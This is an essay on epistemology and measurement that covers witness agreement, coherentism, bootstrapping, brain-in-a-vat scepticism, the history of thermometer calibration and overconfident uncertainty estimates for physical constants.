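Suppose a question has ten possible answers, all equally likely at first. Two witnesses answer independently. Each is right with probability 0.3 and otherwise equally likely to give any of the nine wrong answers. Both give the right answer with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and both give the same wrong answer with probability 0.7 × 0.7/9 = 0.054. If they agree, the probability that they are right is

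0.09/(0.09 + 0.054) = 0.62

The table gives the same calculation for other witnesses.

| Each witness | One report | Two agree | Three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with probability 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Right with probability 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Right with probability 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Right with probability 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Right with probability 0.3, but the others copy the first | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

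Each independent report of an answer multiplies the odds that the answer is right by a fixed ratio. This is the probability that a witness gives the answer if it is right, divided by the probability that a witness gives it if it is wrong. With ten possible answers and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, witnesses who are right with probability 0.3 have a ratio of 0.3/(0.7/9), or about 3.9. For witnesses who are right with probability 0.1, the ratio is 0.1/(0.9/9) = 1, so even a thousand agreeing reports leave the odds unchanged.

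Lewis concluded that each report must have some credibility of its own. Without it, he wrote, agreement among memories would count for no more than the coherence of a novel or a daydream. BonJour disagreed, claiming that enough agreement among independent witnesses would point to the truth even if they were all habitual liars. Roche quotes the passage in full in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*.

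BonJour is right about some liars. When there are ten possible answers, witnesses who are right 30 per cent of the time give false answers more often than true ones, yet their agreement supports the answer. Agreement counts against the answer only when witnesses are right less than 10 per cent of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Michael Huemer (1997) and Erik Olsson (2002) proved more generally that if two reports are independent once the truth or falsity of a claim is fixed, and neither changes the claim's probability by itself, then the two together do not change it either.

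Roche thinks this result is less damaging to coherentism than it appears. If there are ten suspects, a witness's report carries no weight only if the witness is nine times as likely to be a liar, who always accuses the wrong person, as a truth-teller, who never does. That is quite specific information, and Roche argues that coherentism needs to work only when we are ignorant of the witnesses' reliability. If ignorance makes liars and truth-tellers equally likely, each witness is right with probability 0.5, and two who agree are right with probability 0.9. This is a fair reply on BonJour's behalf, but it makes each witness five times as likely to be right as a random guess, and not everyone would accept that ignorance justifies such generous odds.

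Witnesses' independence matters as much as their credibility. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein describes someone trying to confirm a memory by consulting another memory that nobody can check. He compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its report is true. If the second witness copies the first, they will agree whether or not the first is right.

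Even a small risk of copying greatly weakens the evidence. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the second witness copied the first, agreement raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.48 instead of 0.62. If the chance is 50 per cent, it rises to 0.34. Witnesses can also agree on an error without copying, as correlated language models do. If both choose the same tempting answer whenever they are wrong, their agreement lowers the probability to 0.16 for someone who does not know which answer is the tempting one.

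### More coherence without more truth

On Lewis's view, coherence still matters because it can increase credibility that the reports already have. But Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005) proved that no measure of coherence guarantees that, other things being equal, a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true. Both proofs assume that the sources are independent and individually credible, and that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims, not on who makes them.

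One such measure, which Tomoji Shogenji proposed in 1999, divides the probability that two claims are both true by the product of their separate probabilities. If both witnesses make the same claim A, this comes to 1/P(A), so the measure is higher when their agreement is more striking. If two witnesses accuse the same person, their claims have a coherence of 2 when there are two equally likely suspects and 10 when there are ten.

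Now suppose each witness either knows the culprit and tells the truth, or picks a suspect at random. The table shows the probability that they have accused the right person.

| Chance that a witness knows the culprit | Two suspects (coherence 2) | Ten suspects (coherence 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The more coherent accusations are also more likely to be true if the witnesses are fairly likely to know the culprit, but less likely to be true if they probably do not. A measure that ranked the two-suspect case higher would fail in the bottom row instead. Olsson proves more generally that if a measure gives different values to two cases of full agreement, some level of witness reliability will make the more coherent case the less probable one. A measure can avoid this only by giving every case of full agreement the same value.

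One might object that the two cases start from different probabilities, so other things are not equal. In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann ask whether more coherent information is always more credible, other things being equal, and their proof holds fixed both the reliability of the sources and the initial probability of the information.

The following example shows how the order can still reverse. Three witnesses each report a different statement, and there are two possible sets of statements. In both sets, the probability that all three statements are true is 0.1. In set S, exactly one is false with probability 0.3, and all three are false with probability 0.6. In set T, exactly one is false with probability 0.1, and exactly two are false with probability 0.8. Let x be the probability that a witness reports a false statement divided by the probability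 that the witness reports a true one. After all three reports, the probability that everything is true is

Set S: 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3x + 0.6x³)

Set T: 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1x + 0.8x²)

With good witnesses (x = 0.1), this gives 0.77 for S and 0.85 for T. With poor ones (x = 0.6), it gives 0.24 for S and 0.22 for T. The order reverses at x = 1/3. Good witnesses rarely report more than one false statement, so the main risk is a single false one, which is more common in S. Poor witnesses may well report two false statements, which can happen only in T. So whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, the other is more probable at some level of reliability.

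Some coherentists accept these proofs but look for a weaker link between coherence and truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for nearly every established measure of coherence, the more coherent set was usually the more probable one. Others want to keep more conditions fixed when comparing sets. That may well preserve the link, but with enough conditions fixed, it would hold merely by definition.

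A more radical reply rejects the assumption about independence. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, Huemer notes that his own earlier criticism of coherentism relied on it. He now prefers a looser definition of independence and a different definition of a report with no credibility of its own, under which the report has to be worthless only when the other witness does not confirm it. With both changes, agreement can raise a claim's probability. Olsson's encyclopedia entry objects that the usual definitions are better established and that Huemer has shown only that agreement *can* help, not that it must.

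Agreement can still be evidence despite these proofs. In both of their examples above, the reports raised the probability of what the witnesses said. But working out how probable a set of reports is takes more than its coherence. It also requires some idea of how reliable the sources are and how likely the claims were beforehand. Incoherence is easier to interpret, since reports that contradict one another cannot all be true.

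### Supporting perception by perception

If agreement helps only when the sources already have some credibility, we need a reason to think that sources such as eyesight have any. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks what that reason could be. Suppose someone believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. Another person can look and confirm it, but that also relies on perception. So does using a camera, because someone has to look at the photographs. If another instrument reads the photographs, someone still has to read that instrument.

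Alston considers an argument that perception is reliable because 97 per cent of a large set of perceptual beliefs were true. Anyone who gathers the premises by looking and listening already relies on the conclusion in practice. Alston calls this epistemic circularity. It differs from ordinary circular reasoning because the conclusion is not one of the premises.

Alston argues that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. If seeing a tree justifies the belief that there is a tree, unless there is some reason to doubt it, then a person can have justified premises without first showing that perception is reliable. Alston defends this assumption by pointing to the regress that would follow from requiring more. If an experience justified a belief only together with a justified belief that such experiences are reliable, then by the same reasoning that combination would need a further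 belief about its own reliability, and so on. At some point a condition has to be enough by itself, and the experience may as well be that condition.

The circular argument cannot persuade someone who truly doubts perception, because that person will not accept its premises. It also cannot give what Alston calls full reflective justification, in which a person defends every premise by argument, and every premise of those arguments too. Anyone who attempts this soon has to use the reliability of perception as a premise, which makes the argument circular in the crude sense.

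Alston added in later work, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, that a crystal-ball gazer could make a similar claim. *If* the crystal ball is reliable, its record can be used to show that it is. This does not help anyone decide which sources to trust.

### The gauge that checks itself

Jonathan Vogel (2000) turned this kind of circularity into an objection to reliabilism, the view that a reliable process is enough to justify a belief. His example concerns a driver called Roxanne. As Titelbaum describes it, her fuel gauge is in fact reliable, but she has no justification for believing that it is or that it isn't. Each time she looks at it, she reasons as follows:

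- The gauge reads "full".
- The tank is full.
- So the gauge is right this time.

She takes the second step only because of the gauge. After many days, she concludes from its perfect record that the gauge is reliable. Every step uses a reliable process, so reliabilism seems to imply that she knows the gauge is reliable. Vogel thinks she plainly does not, and calls her procedure bootstrapping. The cold-store system would do the same if it recorded the air temperature as 4.02 °C because a thermometer showed 4.02, and then counted the match as a success for the thermometer.

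Stewart Cohen (2002) argued that the problem affects any theory on which a source can provide knowledge before we know that it is reliable. McBride (2017), in *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, recounts Cohen's example of shopping for a red table with his son, who worries that a table they see may be white with red lights shining on it. Cohen replies that the table looks red, so it is red, so it is not a white table under red lights.

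A made-up example shows what is wrong with this reply. Suppose that of 100 tables in such shops, 30 are red, one is white under red lights, and the other 69 do not look red. Before anyone looks, the chance that a table is white under red lights is 1 per cent. Once the table looks red, the 69 are ruled out, and the chance rises to 1 in 31, or about 3 per cent. The table is now very probably red, but its appearance has made the son's worry slightly more likely to be true.

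One response is to require that we know a source is reliable before it can give us knowledge. But if we can learn that it is reliable only by knowing that some of its outputs are true, we need each piece of knowledge before we can have the other. Checking the outputs against another source does not help, because we would first have to know that the other source is reliable. This is the ancient problem of the criterion, and it leads to scepticism about everything.

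Coherentism does not avoid the problem either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Van Cleve points out that a coherentist could follow the same steps as Roxanne. The only difference is that the beliefs about the tank and the belief about the gauge would become justified at the same time.

### A test that could not have failed

Philosophers disagree about where Roxanne goes wrong. Some say circular arguments fail only as a way of persuading doubters, which explains why she couldn't convince a suspicious mechanic. But in Vogel's story nobody doubts the gauge, and Roxanne's reasoning still seems to give her no knowledge.

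A better diagnosis is that her test could not have failed. If the gauge had been stuck on "full", she would have believed the tank was full and recorded another success. A hundred successes were certain whether or not the gauge worked, so by Bayes' theorem they leave the odds that it works unchanged. Suppose she instead dips a rod into the tank, and the rod would agree with a working gauge 95 per cent of the time and with a faulty one 20 per cent. A single match would then multiply those odds by 4.75.

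Some philosophers build this idea into the definition of knowledge, holding that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. This rules out Roxanne's conclusion but also seems to rule out some ordinary knowledge. Someone who left ice cubes in the sun for hours on a hot day surely knows that they have melted, yet would believe it even if they somehow had not. This objection does not affect the point about tests, which requires only that the evidence be more likely if the conclusion is true than if it is false. Roxanne's list of successes fails even this weaker requirement, which hours of hot sun meet.

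The diagnosis also shows what we can learn from the coherence of our perceptions. Alvin Goldman suggests that if sight were *randomly* unreliable, it would produce many inconsistent beliefs, and we would notice. Our perceptions could therefore fail to agree, and the fact that they usually do agree is evidence against random unreliability. But as the encyclopedia points out, if sight were *systematically* unreliable, we might still believe it was reliable.

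### Basic trust

Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, mocked the idea of using reasoning to prove that reason is reliable. He compared it to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him. Reid still held that our faculties are reliable, as a first principle that we know by common sense and without argument. But we then have to trust common sense about its own reliability, which is like taking the man's word that he is honest.

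Crispin Wright (2004) tries to avoid this by distinguishing justification based on evidence from *entitlement*, which needs no evidence. Following Wittgenstein, he argues that every inquiry has to take some things for granted, just as a door can turn only if its hinges stay in place. Someone who refused to trust perception until they had proved it reliable could not investigate anything. But a sceptic can accept all this, because it shows that trusting perception is sensible in practice without showing that perception is accurate.

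Even if this defence works for perception, it does not extend to most instruments. Alston calls a source basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability must use premises from that source. Perception as a whole seems to be basic. Roxanne's gauge is not, because she could dip a rod into the tank or measure how much fuel it takes to fill the tank, so she need not trust the gauge without evidence. For an AI system with no other access to temperature, the thermometers might be basic, but a technician could still check them with a bucket of ice.

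### When everything might be an illusion

The problem becomes more general if every source could be wrong together. In one thought experiment, a scientist keeps a brain alive in a vat, and a computer feeds it the signals it would receive in a normal life. David Chalmers sets out the sceptical argument in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*. His counterpart in a vat believes that it is writing at a desk in Tucson, and this seems to be false. Chalmers would have the same experience whether or not he were in a vat. If he does not know that he is outside a vat, it seems to follow that he does not know he is at a desk, or even that he has a body.

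Hilary Putnam replied in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that a brain that had always been in a vat could not truly say that it was in one. Words refer to things partly because of causal connections between the speaker and those things. Such a brain has never had contact with real vats, so its word "vat" would refer at most to whatever in the computer produces its experience of vats. The brain is not inside that, so its sentence "I am a brain in a vat" would be false. The sentence is also false when a normal person says it, so Putnam concluded that it is false whoever says it.

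Putnam's argument does not cover someone whose brain was put in a vat last night, because that person's words still refer to ordinary things. It may also fail to address what worries people. A brain that had always been in a vat could repeat the argument, and the conclusion would be true in the brain's own language, but a scientist standing beside it could still correctly describe it as a brain in a vat.

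In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers argues that we cannot rule out living in a computer simulation, but that in a perfect simulation most of our beliefs would be true. Tables and desks would still exist, but they would ultimately consist of bits in a computer. When physicists discovered that tables are mostly empty space, they did not show that there are no tables, and Chalmers would treat the discovery of a simulation similarly.

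Chalmers concedes that people in a simulation would have some false beliefs. Gaultier (2023) collects examples from his writings, including the beliefs that our universe is the ultimate reality, that quarks are its lowest level, and that flowers are not digital. Chalmers regards most of these as scientific or philosophical beliefs rather than everyday ones. Some everyday predictions might fail too. A person in the simulation could be right about every table in the house but wrongly expect the tables to be there tomorrow, if someone unplugged the computer tonight.

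Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, rejects an earlier step in the argument, that we should take seriously the possibility that we live in a simulation. He leaves aside how many of our beliefs would be true if we did. The two replies are compatible, since the possibility could be both remote and less damaging than it first appears.

### An error or a different unit

If Chalmers is right, a perfectly uniform "illusion" may not be an error. The same could be true of a thermometer. Suppose an AI system has only ever had temperature information from the cold store's three thermometers, and uses "degree" for whatever they show. It sees water freeze when they show 2 and concludes that water freezes at 2 degrees. It learns that milk keeps well at 6. When it calculates an ideal refrigerator's power, it finds that it must add about 271 to each reading, whereas people using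 Celsius add about 273. None of these beliefs is false, because the system is using a scale with a different zero, as people who use kelvins do.

The system that actually runs the cold store, by contrast, learned from people that water freezes at 0 °C, and people who use Celsius chose its set point. When it compares those numbers with the readings, it mixes two scales. At a set point of 1 °C, it predicts that the water will stay liquid, but the water freezes, so the prediction is false whatever unit is used.

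Whether a uniform distortion is an error therefore depends on how much it covers. Subtracting 2 from every temperature the system uses, including the cold store readings, the set point and the freezing point of water, would change only the scale and leave the relations among the temperatures the same. Subtracting 2 from the readings alone would change how they relate to everything else.

The analogy between the thermometers and a perfect simulation fails because a perfect simulation includes everything its inhabitants could use as a check, so simulated ice melts at the temperature that simulated thermometers show. The fault in the cold store affects only three thermometers. It does not change the temperature at which ice melts or milk and water freeze. People outside the room also use the Celsius scale, and the system's readings must match theirs for it to follow instructions such as "keep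 the milk below 5 °C".

It also matters when a distortion began. If the thermometers' shared error began only at noon, even a system with no outside information would make mistakes, because it learned in the morning that water freezes at 0, and in the afternoon water freezes when the thermometers show 2. Similarly, if someone entered a vat last night, their word "desk" would still refer to desks in the world they left, so their belief that they are sitting at a desk would be false.

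## How instruments were calibrated before any standard existed

The thermometers in the cold store are wrong because their readings conflict with a scale that people outside the room already share. The scientists who created that scale could compare their first thermometers only with other thermometers. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes how they managed. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) gives an account of the book, and a set of NYU lecture notes, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, reproduces many of its tables.

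### Three liquids, three temperatures

You can make a simple thermometer by putting a tube of liquid in melting ice and marking the level 0, then putting it in the steam from boiling water, marking the level 100, and dividing the distance between the marks into 100 equal steps. The table shows the readings of three such thermometers under the same conditions.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
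| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The thermometers agree at 0 and 100 only because their makers set them that way. Equal steps on the scale correspond to equal changes in temperature only if the liquid expands evenly, so at most one of these thermometers can be right between those points. The obvious test is to measure how each liquid's volume changes with temperature, but that requires a thermometer already known to be right.

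Nobody can observe the temperature X directly, so people calculate it from something they can observe, such as the height Y of a column of liquid, using a law X = f(Y). Testing the law requires values of both X and Y, but the only values of X come from the law itself. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means relating to a law).

Even the fixed points were unreliable at first. When the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometers in 1776, the best instruments differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air. The water then reached 112.2 °C before boiling explosively. Steam at standard pressure gave steadier readings than the water itself, so it was the better standard.

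De Luc also tried to find the best liquid for thermometers by mixing equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 °C. If every degree of warming takes the same amount of heat, the mixture should be at 50 °C. In his results, converted to Celsius, the mercury thermometer read 48.3 °C in the mixture, alcohol 42.1 and water 24.0, so he chose mercury. But John Dalton argued that such mixtures had to be hotter than De Luc calculated, and René-Just Haüy's theory implied that they were cooler. De Luc's assumption was nearly right, but checking it would have required a trustworthy thermometer.

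*Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) describes Ernst Mach's view that no liquid expands more evenly than another until people choose one as the standard. To Mach, choosing mercury over another liquid was like choosing Celsius over Fahrenheit. Tal objects that experiments limited the choice, because some types of thermometer gave much more reproducible results than others.

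### Regnault's test

Henri Victor Regnault published the most important of these experiments in 1847. He built thermometers of the same type in different ways and tested whether they agreed with one another, rather than trying to prove that one type was true. If a type always gives the true temperature, all thermometers of that type must agree. This test of "comparability" needs no theory of heat, only the assumption that a thing has one temperature at a time.

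Regnault compared mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass. The first column of the table gives the reading of an air thermometer under the same conditions.

| Air thermometer | Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Ordinary glass | Green glass | Swedish glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 °C | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 200 °C | 201.25 | 199.70 | 200.80 | 200.50 |
| 250 °C | 253.00 | 250.05 | 251.85 | 251.44 |
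| 350 °C | 360.50 | 354.00 | – | – |

In the last row, two mercury thermometers differ by 6.5 degrees, so at least one of them is wrong by 3.25 degrees or more, whatever the true temperature is. A mercury thermometer's reading depends on how much more the mercury expands than the glass, and different glasses expand differently. Air expands about 20 times as much as mercury, so the glass matters much less in an air thermometer.

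Regnault then compared two air thermometers, one containing air about a quarter less dense than the air in the other. In six comparisons between about 96 and 340 °C, their readings never differed by more than 0.29 degrees. He concluded that above 100 °C only the air thermometer could be used with confidence.

The air thermometers' agreement did not prove them right, because changing the density could reveal only errors that depended on density. If the pressure of air rose unevenly with temperature, but in the same way at every density, all air thermometers could read 210 °C when the true temperature was 200 °C and still agree. Regnault could have varied something else, but there is always another condition to vary, so at some point he had to judge that he had tested enough.

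A further comparison showed that gases do not all behave alike. When an air thermometer read 320.68 °C, one filled with a sulphur gas read 317.73 °C. NYU points out that several types of thermometer might have passed Regnault's test while disagreeing with one another, or none might have passed. In either case, the test would not have singled out one type.

William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) later defined an absolute temperature scale using the theory of heat engines, without relying on the expansion of any particular substance. According to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, his experiments with James Joule established that Regnault's air thermometers agreed in practice with this scale. This was stronger evidence for air thermometers than another comparison among them would have been, because testing them against Thomson's scale could have exposed an error they all shared.

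### Building a better standard from a worse one

Regnault's air thermometer relied on a mercury thermometer to measure the temperature of the air in thin tubes outside the heated part. This was reasonable because the tubes held little air, and mercury thermometers agreed well with air thermometers at the moderate temperatures there.

A calculation shows how little the mercury thermometer's errors mattered. Suppose the tubes have a fiftieth of the bulb's volume, the air in them is at 20 °C, and the bulb is at 300 °C. By the gas law, an error of 1 degree in the tubes' temperature changes the result for the bulb by

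0.02 × (573/293)² ≈ 0.08 degree

where 573 and 293 are the two temperatures in kelvins. An instrument can therefore be more accurate than one of its parts. Once scientists had the air thermometer, they could use it to correct mercury thermometers at high temperatures.

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists start with a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use that to correct the first. The earliest standard was the human body. People first accepted thermoscopes, instruments that indicate changes in heat without numbers, because they roughly matched what people felt. But Isaac (2019) notes in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* that thermoscopes also contradicted those feelings, showing that caves are warmer in summer than in winter. People then trusted the instrument over their sensations.

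Measurements of mercury's freezing point show the strengths and limits of this process. Henry Cavendish designed an experiment to measure it, but he assumed, without proof, that mercury contracts regularly until it freezes. In 1837, Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point as −40.5 °C with a thermocouple, which indicates temperature through the electric current from a junction of two metals. According to NYU, six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of this.

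The modern value is −38.8 °C, so all these readings were more than a degree too low. Pouillet had checked the thermocouple against an air thermometer, so his methods were not completely independent. Their agreement ruled out large errors in any one method but not a smaller error in all of them.

Tal argues that the circular dependence between instruments and theory need not be vicious. Scientists can improve their understanding of what temperature is and their ways of measuring it together, without settling either first. Thomson, for example, revised his temperature scale after Joule's work on energy. This resembles coherentism about justification, except that experiments can force a change. A thermometer maker may want mercury in crystal and mercury in ordinary glass to agree at 350 °C, but has to test whether they do.

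### An inaccurate method or a different quantity?

Regnault assumed that all his thermometers measured the same thing. *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement* (Jalloh, 2024) discusses Eran Tal's argument that this assumption cannot be tested separately from the instruments' accuracy. When two procedures give different results, either at least one is inaccurate or they are measuring different quantities. Tal argues that no possible evidence could force scientists to choose between these explanations, because an unknown systematic error could always account for the difference.

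Suppose an oral thermometer shows 37.0 °C and an infrared thermometer pointed at the forehead shows 34.5 °C. The infrared thermometer may read body temperature 2.5 degrees too low, or it may correctly measure skin temperature. In a colder room, the infrared thermometer shows 33.5 °C while the oral thermometer still shows 37.0 °C. Either the infrared thermometer's error has grown or the skin has cooled. If body temperature is x and the infrared thermometer shows x + d in a given room, that reading can always be either a measurement of x with error d or a correct measurement of something else.

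According to Tal, scientists decide whether two procedures measure the same quantity by modeling each measuring process. A model of how heat flows from the body through the skin to the room would predict the differences of 2.5 and 3.5 degrees. The maker could then add these differences to the infrared thermometer's readings so that it reports body temperature. If the corrected results agree within their uncertainties, scientists can reasonably treat the two procedures as measuring one quantity. But this decision depends on how accurate the model is, and scientists had to assume a common quantity before they could call the differences errors and correct them.

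Official world time also depends on such models. The definition of the second refers to caesium atoms at absolute zero, but no clock can operate there, so scientists calculate corrections. Coordinated Universal Time is a weighted average of many atomic clocks that gives more weight to those that have stayed closer to past averages. According to Isaac, Tal concludes that we learn about the clocks' behaviour from the resulting stability, not directly about a regularity in nature. Isaac replies that regular comparisons with caesium atoms also tie the average to something outside the network. Without those comparisons, the clocks would be more like the sensors that corrected one another until they agreed on a wrong value.

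Jalloh thinks dimensional analysis can provide independent evidence that two procedures measure the same quantity. Dimensional analysis checks that both sides of a physical equation have the same kind of unit. Pressure, for instance, is force divided by area, so a procedure whose equation yields force divided by length cannot be measuring pressure. Such evidence matters most when scientists extend a scale beyond the range of the old instruments. A new pressure gauge might agree with an old one at low pressures but go wrong at high pressures, where there is nothing to compare it with.

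Dimensional analysis can also reveal that a model has left something out. Suppose a clockmaker believes that a pendulum's period depends only on its length and mass. No combination of metres and kilograms gives seconds, so the period must also depend on something else, in this case the strength of gravity. A pendulum clock set in Paris therefore runs slow near the equator, where gravity is weaker. Using Percy Bridgman's work as his example, Jalloh argues that dimensional analysis helped physicists find and remove a systematic error in high-pressure experiments.

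Dimensional analysis provides a check that doesn't depend on the model of a particular instrument. It can show that two procedures measure different quantities, but it gives weaker support to the claim that they measure the same one, because different quantities can have the same dimension. Skin temperature and body temperature do, as do energy and torque. Dimensional analysis also can't detect a fixed offset or scale error, since a pressure gauge that reads 5 per cent high still gives a reading in units of pressure.

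### Can different methods agree and still be wrong?

Chang concludes that scientific progress cannot mean getting closer to the truth, because nobody can compare measurements with reality except through other measurements. Isaac defends measurement realism, the view that successful measurements represent features of the world that do not depend on human interests. His main evidence is that methods based on different theories often converge on the same value.

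Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole of a substance, is one of his examples. Jean Perrin estimated it from Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan measured the charge of one electron using oil drops, then divided the charge of a mole of electrons by it. With modern figures, this gives

96,485 coulombs / (1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs) = 6.02 × 10²³

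Perrin estimated Avogadro's number from Brownian motion, which was only a source of noise in Millikan's estimate. Other scientists obtained similar values from the radiation of hot bodies and the blue of the sky. If these methods had unrelated errors, they would be unlikely to produce the same wrong number.

Isaac also emphasises precision. In the late nineteenth century, different methods often agreed on Avogadro's constant only to within a power of ten, but by 2014 scientists knew it to more than nine significant figures. Scientists can remove an anomaly by redrawing the boundary between birds and dinosaurs, but they cannot redefine the difference between 6.02 and 6.20. Repeated measurements can converge only if nature is stable enough.

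All these methods assume that matter consists of particles, so their agreement does not independently prove that it does. Isaac claims only that successful measurement reveals "fixed points", such as the boiling point of water, and the distances between them on a scale. An offset shared by every thermometer would leave those distances unchanged, so his realism does not settle where zero lies. He makes a stronger claim when he calls convergence incontrovertible evidence of fixed points. Agreeing results may well reflect something stable, but the value they agree on can still be wrong, as the record of physical constants shows.

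### The record of physical constants

Physicists have measured the same constants for generations, so they can check the uncertainties they stated earlier against later results. In 1929 Raymond Birge began a collective effort to combine the best available measurements of the constants into consistent values (Grégis, 2019, *Assessing accuracy in measurement*).

One of these constants was the speed of light. In 1935 Albert Michelson's collaborators published a value of 299,774 kilometres per second, based on nearly 3,000 readings with a rotating mirror. Wilmer Anderson and August Hüttel each used an electrically controlled beam, and both found 299,771. In 1942 Birge recommended 299,776, with an uncertainty of 4. The modern value is 299,792.458, so his recommendation was off by about four times its stated uncertainty. If the errors were normally distributed with that uncertainty, the chance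 of an error this large would be about 1 in 25,000.

Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, found that physicists consistently understated their errors, and not only for the speed of light. The blog Overcoming Bias reports their figures. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7 per cent missed by more than their 98 per cent intervals allowed, when only 2 per cent should have. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share ranged from 7 to 57 per cent, with a median of 14. The lowest figure could be chance, since one miss in a set of 14 is 7 per cent, but the overall pattern is hard to explain that way.

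Henrion and Fischhoff's explanation is that assessing unknown systematic errors always requires some subjective judgement, and people tend to be overconfident. When psychologists ask people for 98 per cent intervals, 20 to 45 per cent of the true values typically fall outside them. Physicists did better in the set of 306 but not always in the smaller sets.

Another reason is that laboratories often based their stated errors on the scatter of their own repeated readings, taken under carefully controlled conditions (Youden, 1961, *Systematic errors in physical constants*). As in the cold store, this scatter leaves out the systematic error.

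Expectations can also make results agree. Birge later suggested that physicists look for faults in an experiment while its result is far from the accepted value, and stop looking when it comes close. Consistent with this, Bailey (2016) found in *Not Normal* that physics measurements published close together in time agreed better than those published further apart, though medical studies did not show this pattern. Shared methods could also produce the pattern in physics.

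Bailey also compared 320 measurements of seven physical constants in pairs. In 14 per cent of the pairs, the values differed by more than three times their combined uncertainty, compared with 0.27 per cent expected from a normal distribution. One bad measurement can cause disagreements in many pairs, and measurements of Newton's gravitational constant accounted for some of the worst. Without that constant, large disagreements were less common but still more frequent than a normal distribution predicts.

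Blind comparisons gave no better results. When laboratories measured the same sample without knowing the expected value or one another's results, 23 per cent of pairs differed by more than three times their combined uncertainty. These laboratories varied in quality, and the most experienced national ones had far fewer extreme disagreements on physical standards. Some large errors were plain mistakes. One laboratory reported radioactivity of 139,352 units, with an uncertainty of 0.82, in water where the true value was about 31.

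Some causes are hard to anticipate. The Large Electron–Positron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, ran for five years before anyone operating it suspected that local trains were affecting its measurements of a particle's mass. Better monitoring then revealed unexpected changes in the magnetic field, and physicists traced them to electric current that leaked from the railway and flowed through the accelerator's vacuum pipe.

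Researchers can reduce the influence of expectations by hiding the result from themselves. In a 2021 measurement of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, someone outside the Fermilab team changed the rate of the experiment's clock by a secret amount. The team learned the amount only after finishing its analysis, so nobody could stop looking for errors just because the answer seemed right. Hiding the result prevents one source of false agreement, but it cannot remove an error in the apparatus.

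The history of thermometers and physical constants supports limited confidence in measurements that agree. Comparing instruments of different designs can rule out bad ones, as it did for mercury thermometers at high temperatures, and can reveal unexpected discrepancies. But progress depends on new methods that do not share the old errors and are precise enough to expose them.

For the speed of light, such methods arrived after the Second World War. In 1947 Louis Essen used radio waves in a metal cavity and found 299,793, but his uncertainty of 9 was too large to rule out Birge's value. Two years later, Carl Aslakson compared radar measurements with distances that surveyors had measured on the ground. The two agreed if the speed of light was 299,792.4, with an uncertainty of 2.4. Aslakson's value differed from Birge's by about 3.5 times their combined uncertainty, and more precise measurements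 soon supported it. Taking another 3,000 readings with the rotating mirror would probably have made physicists more confident in the wrong value.
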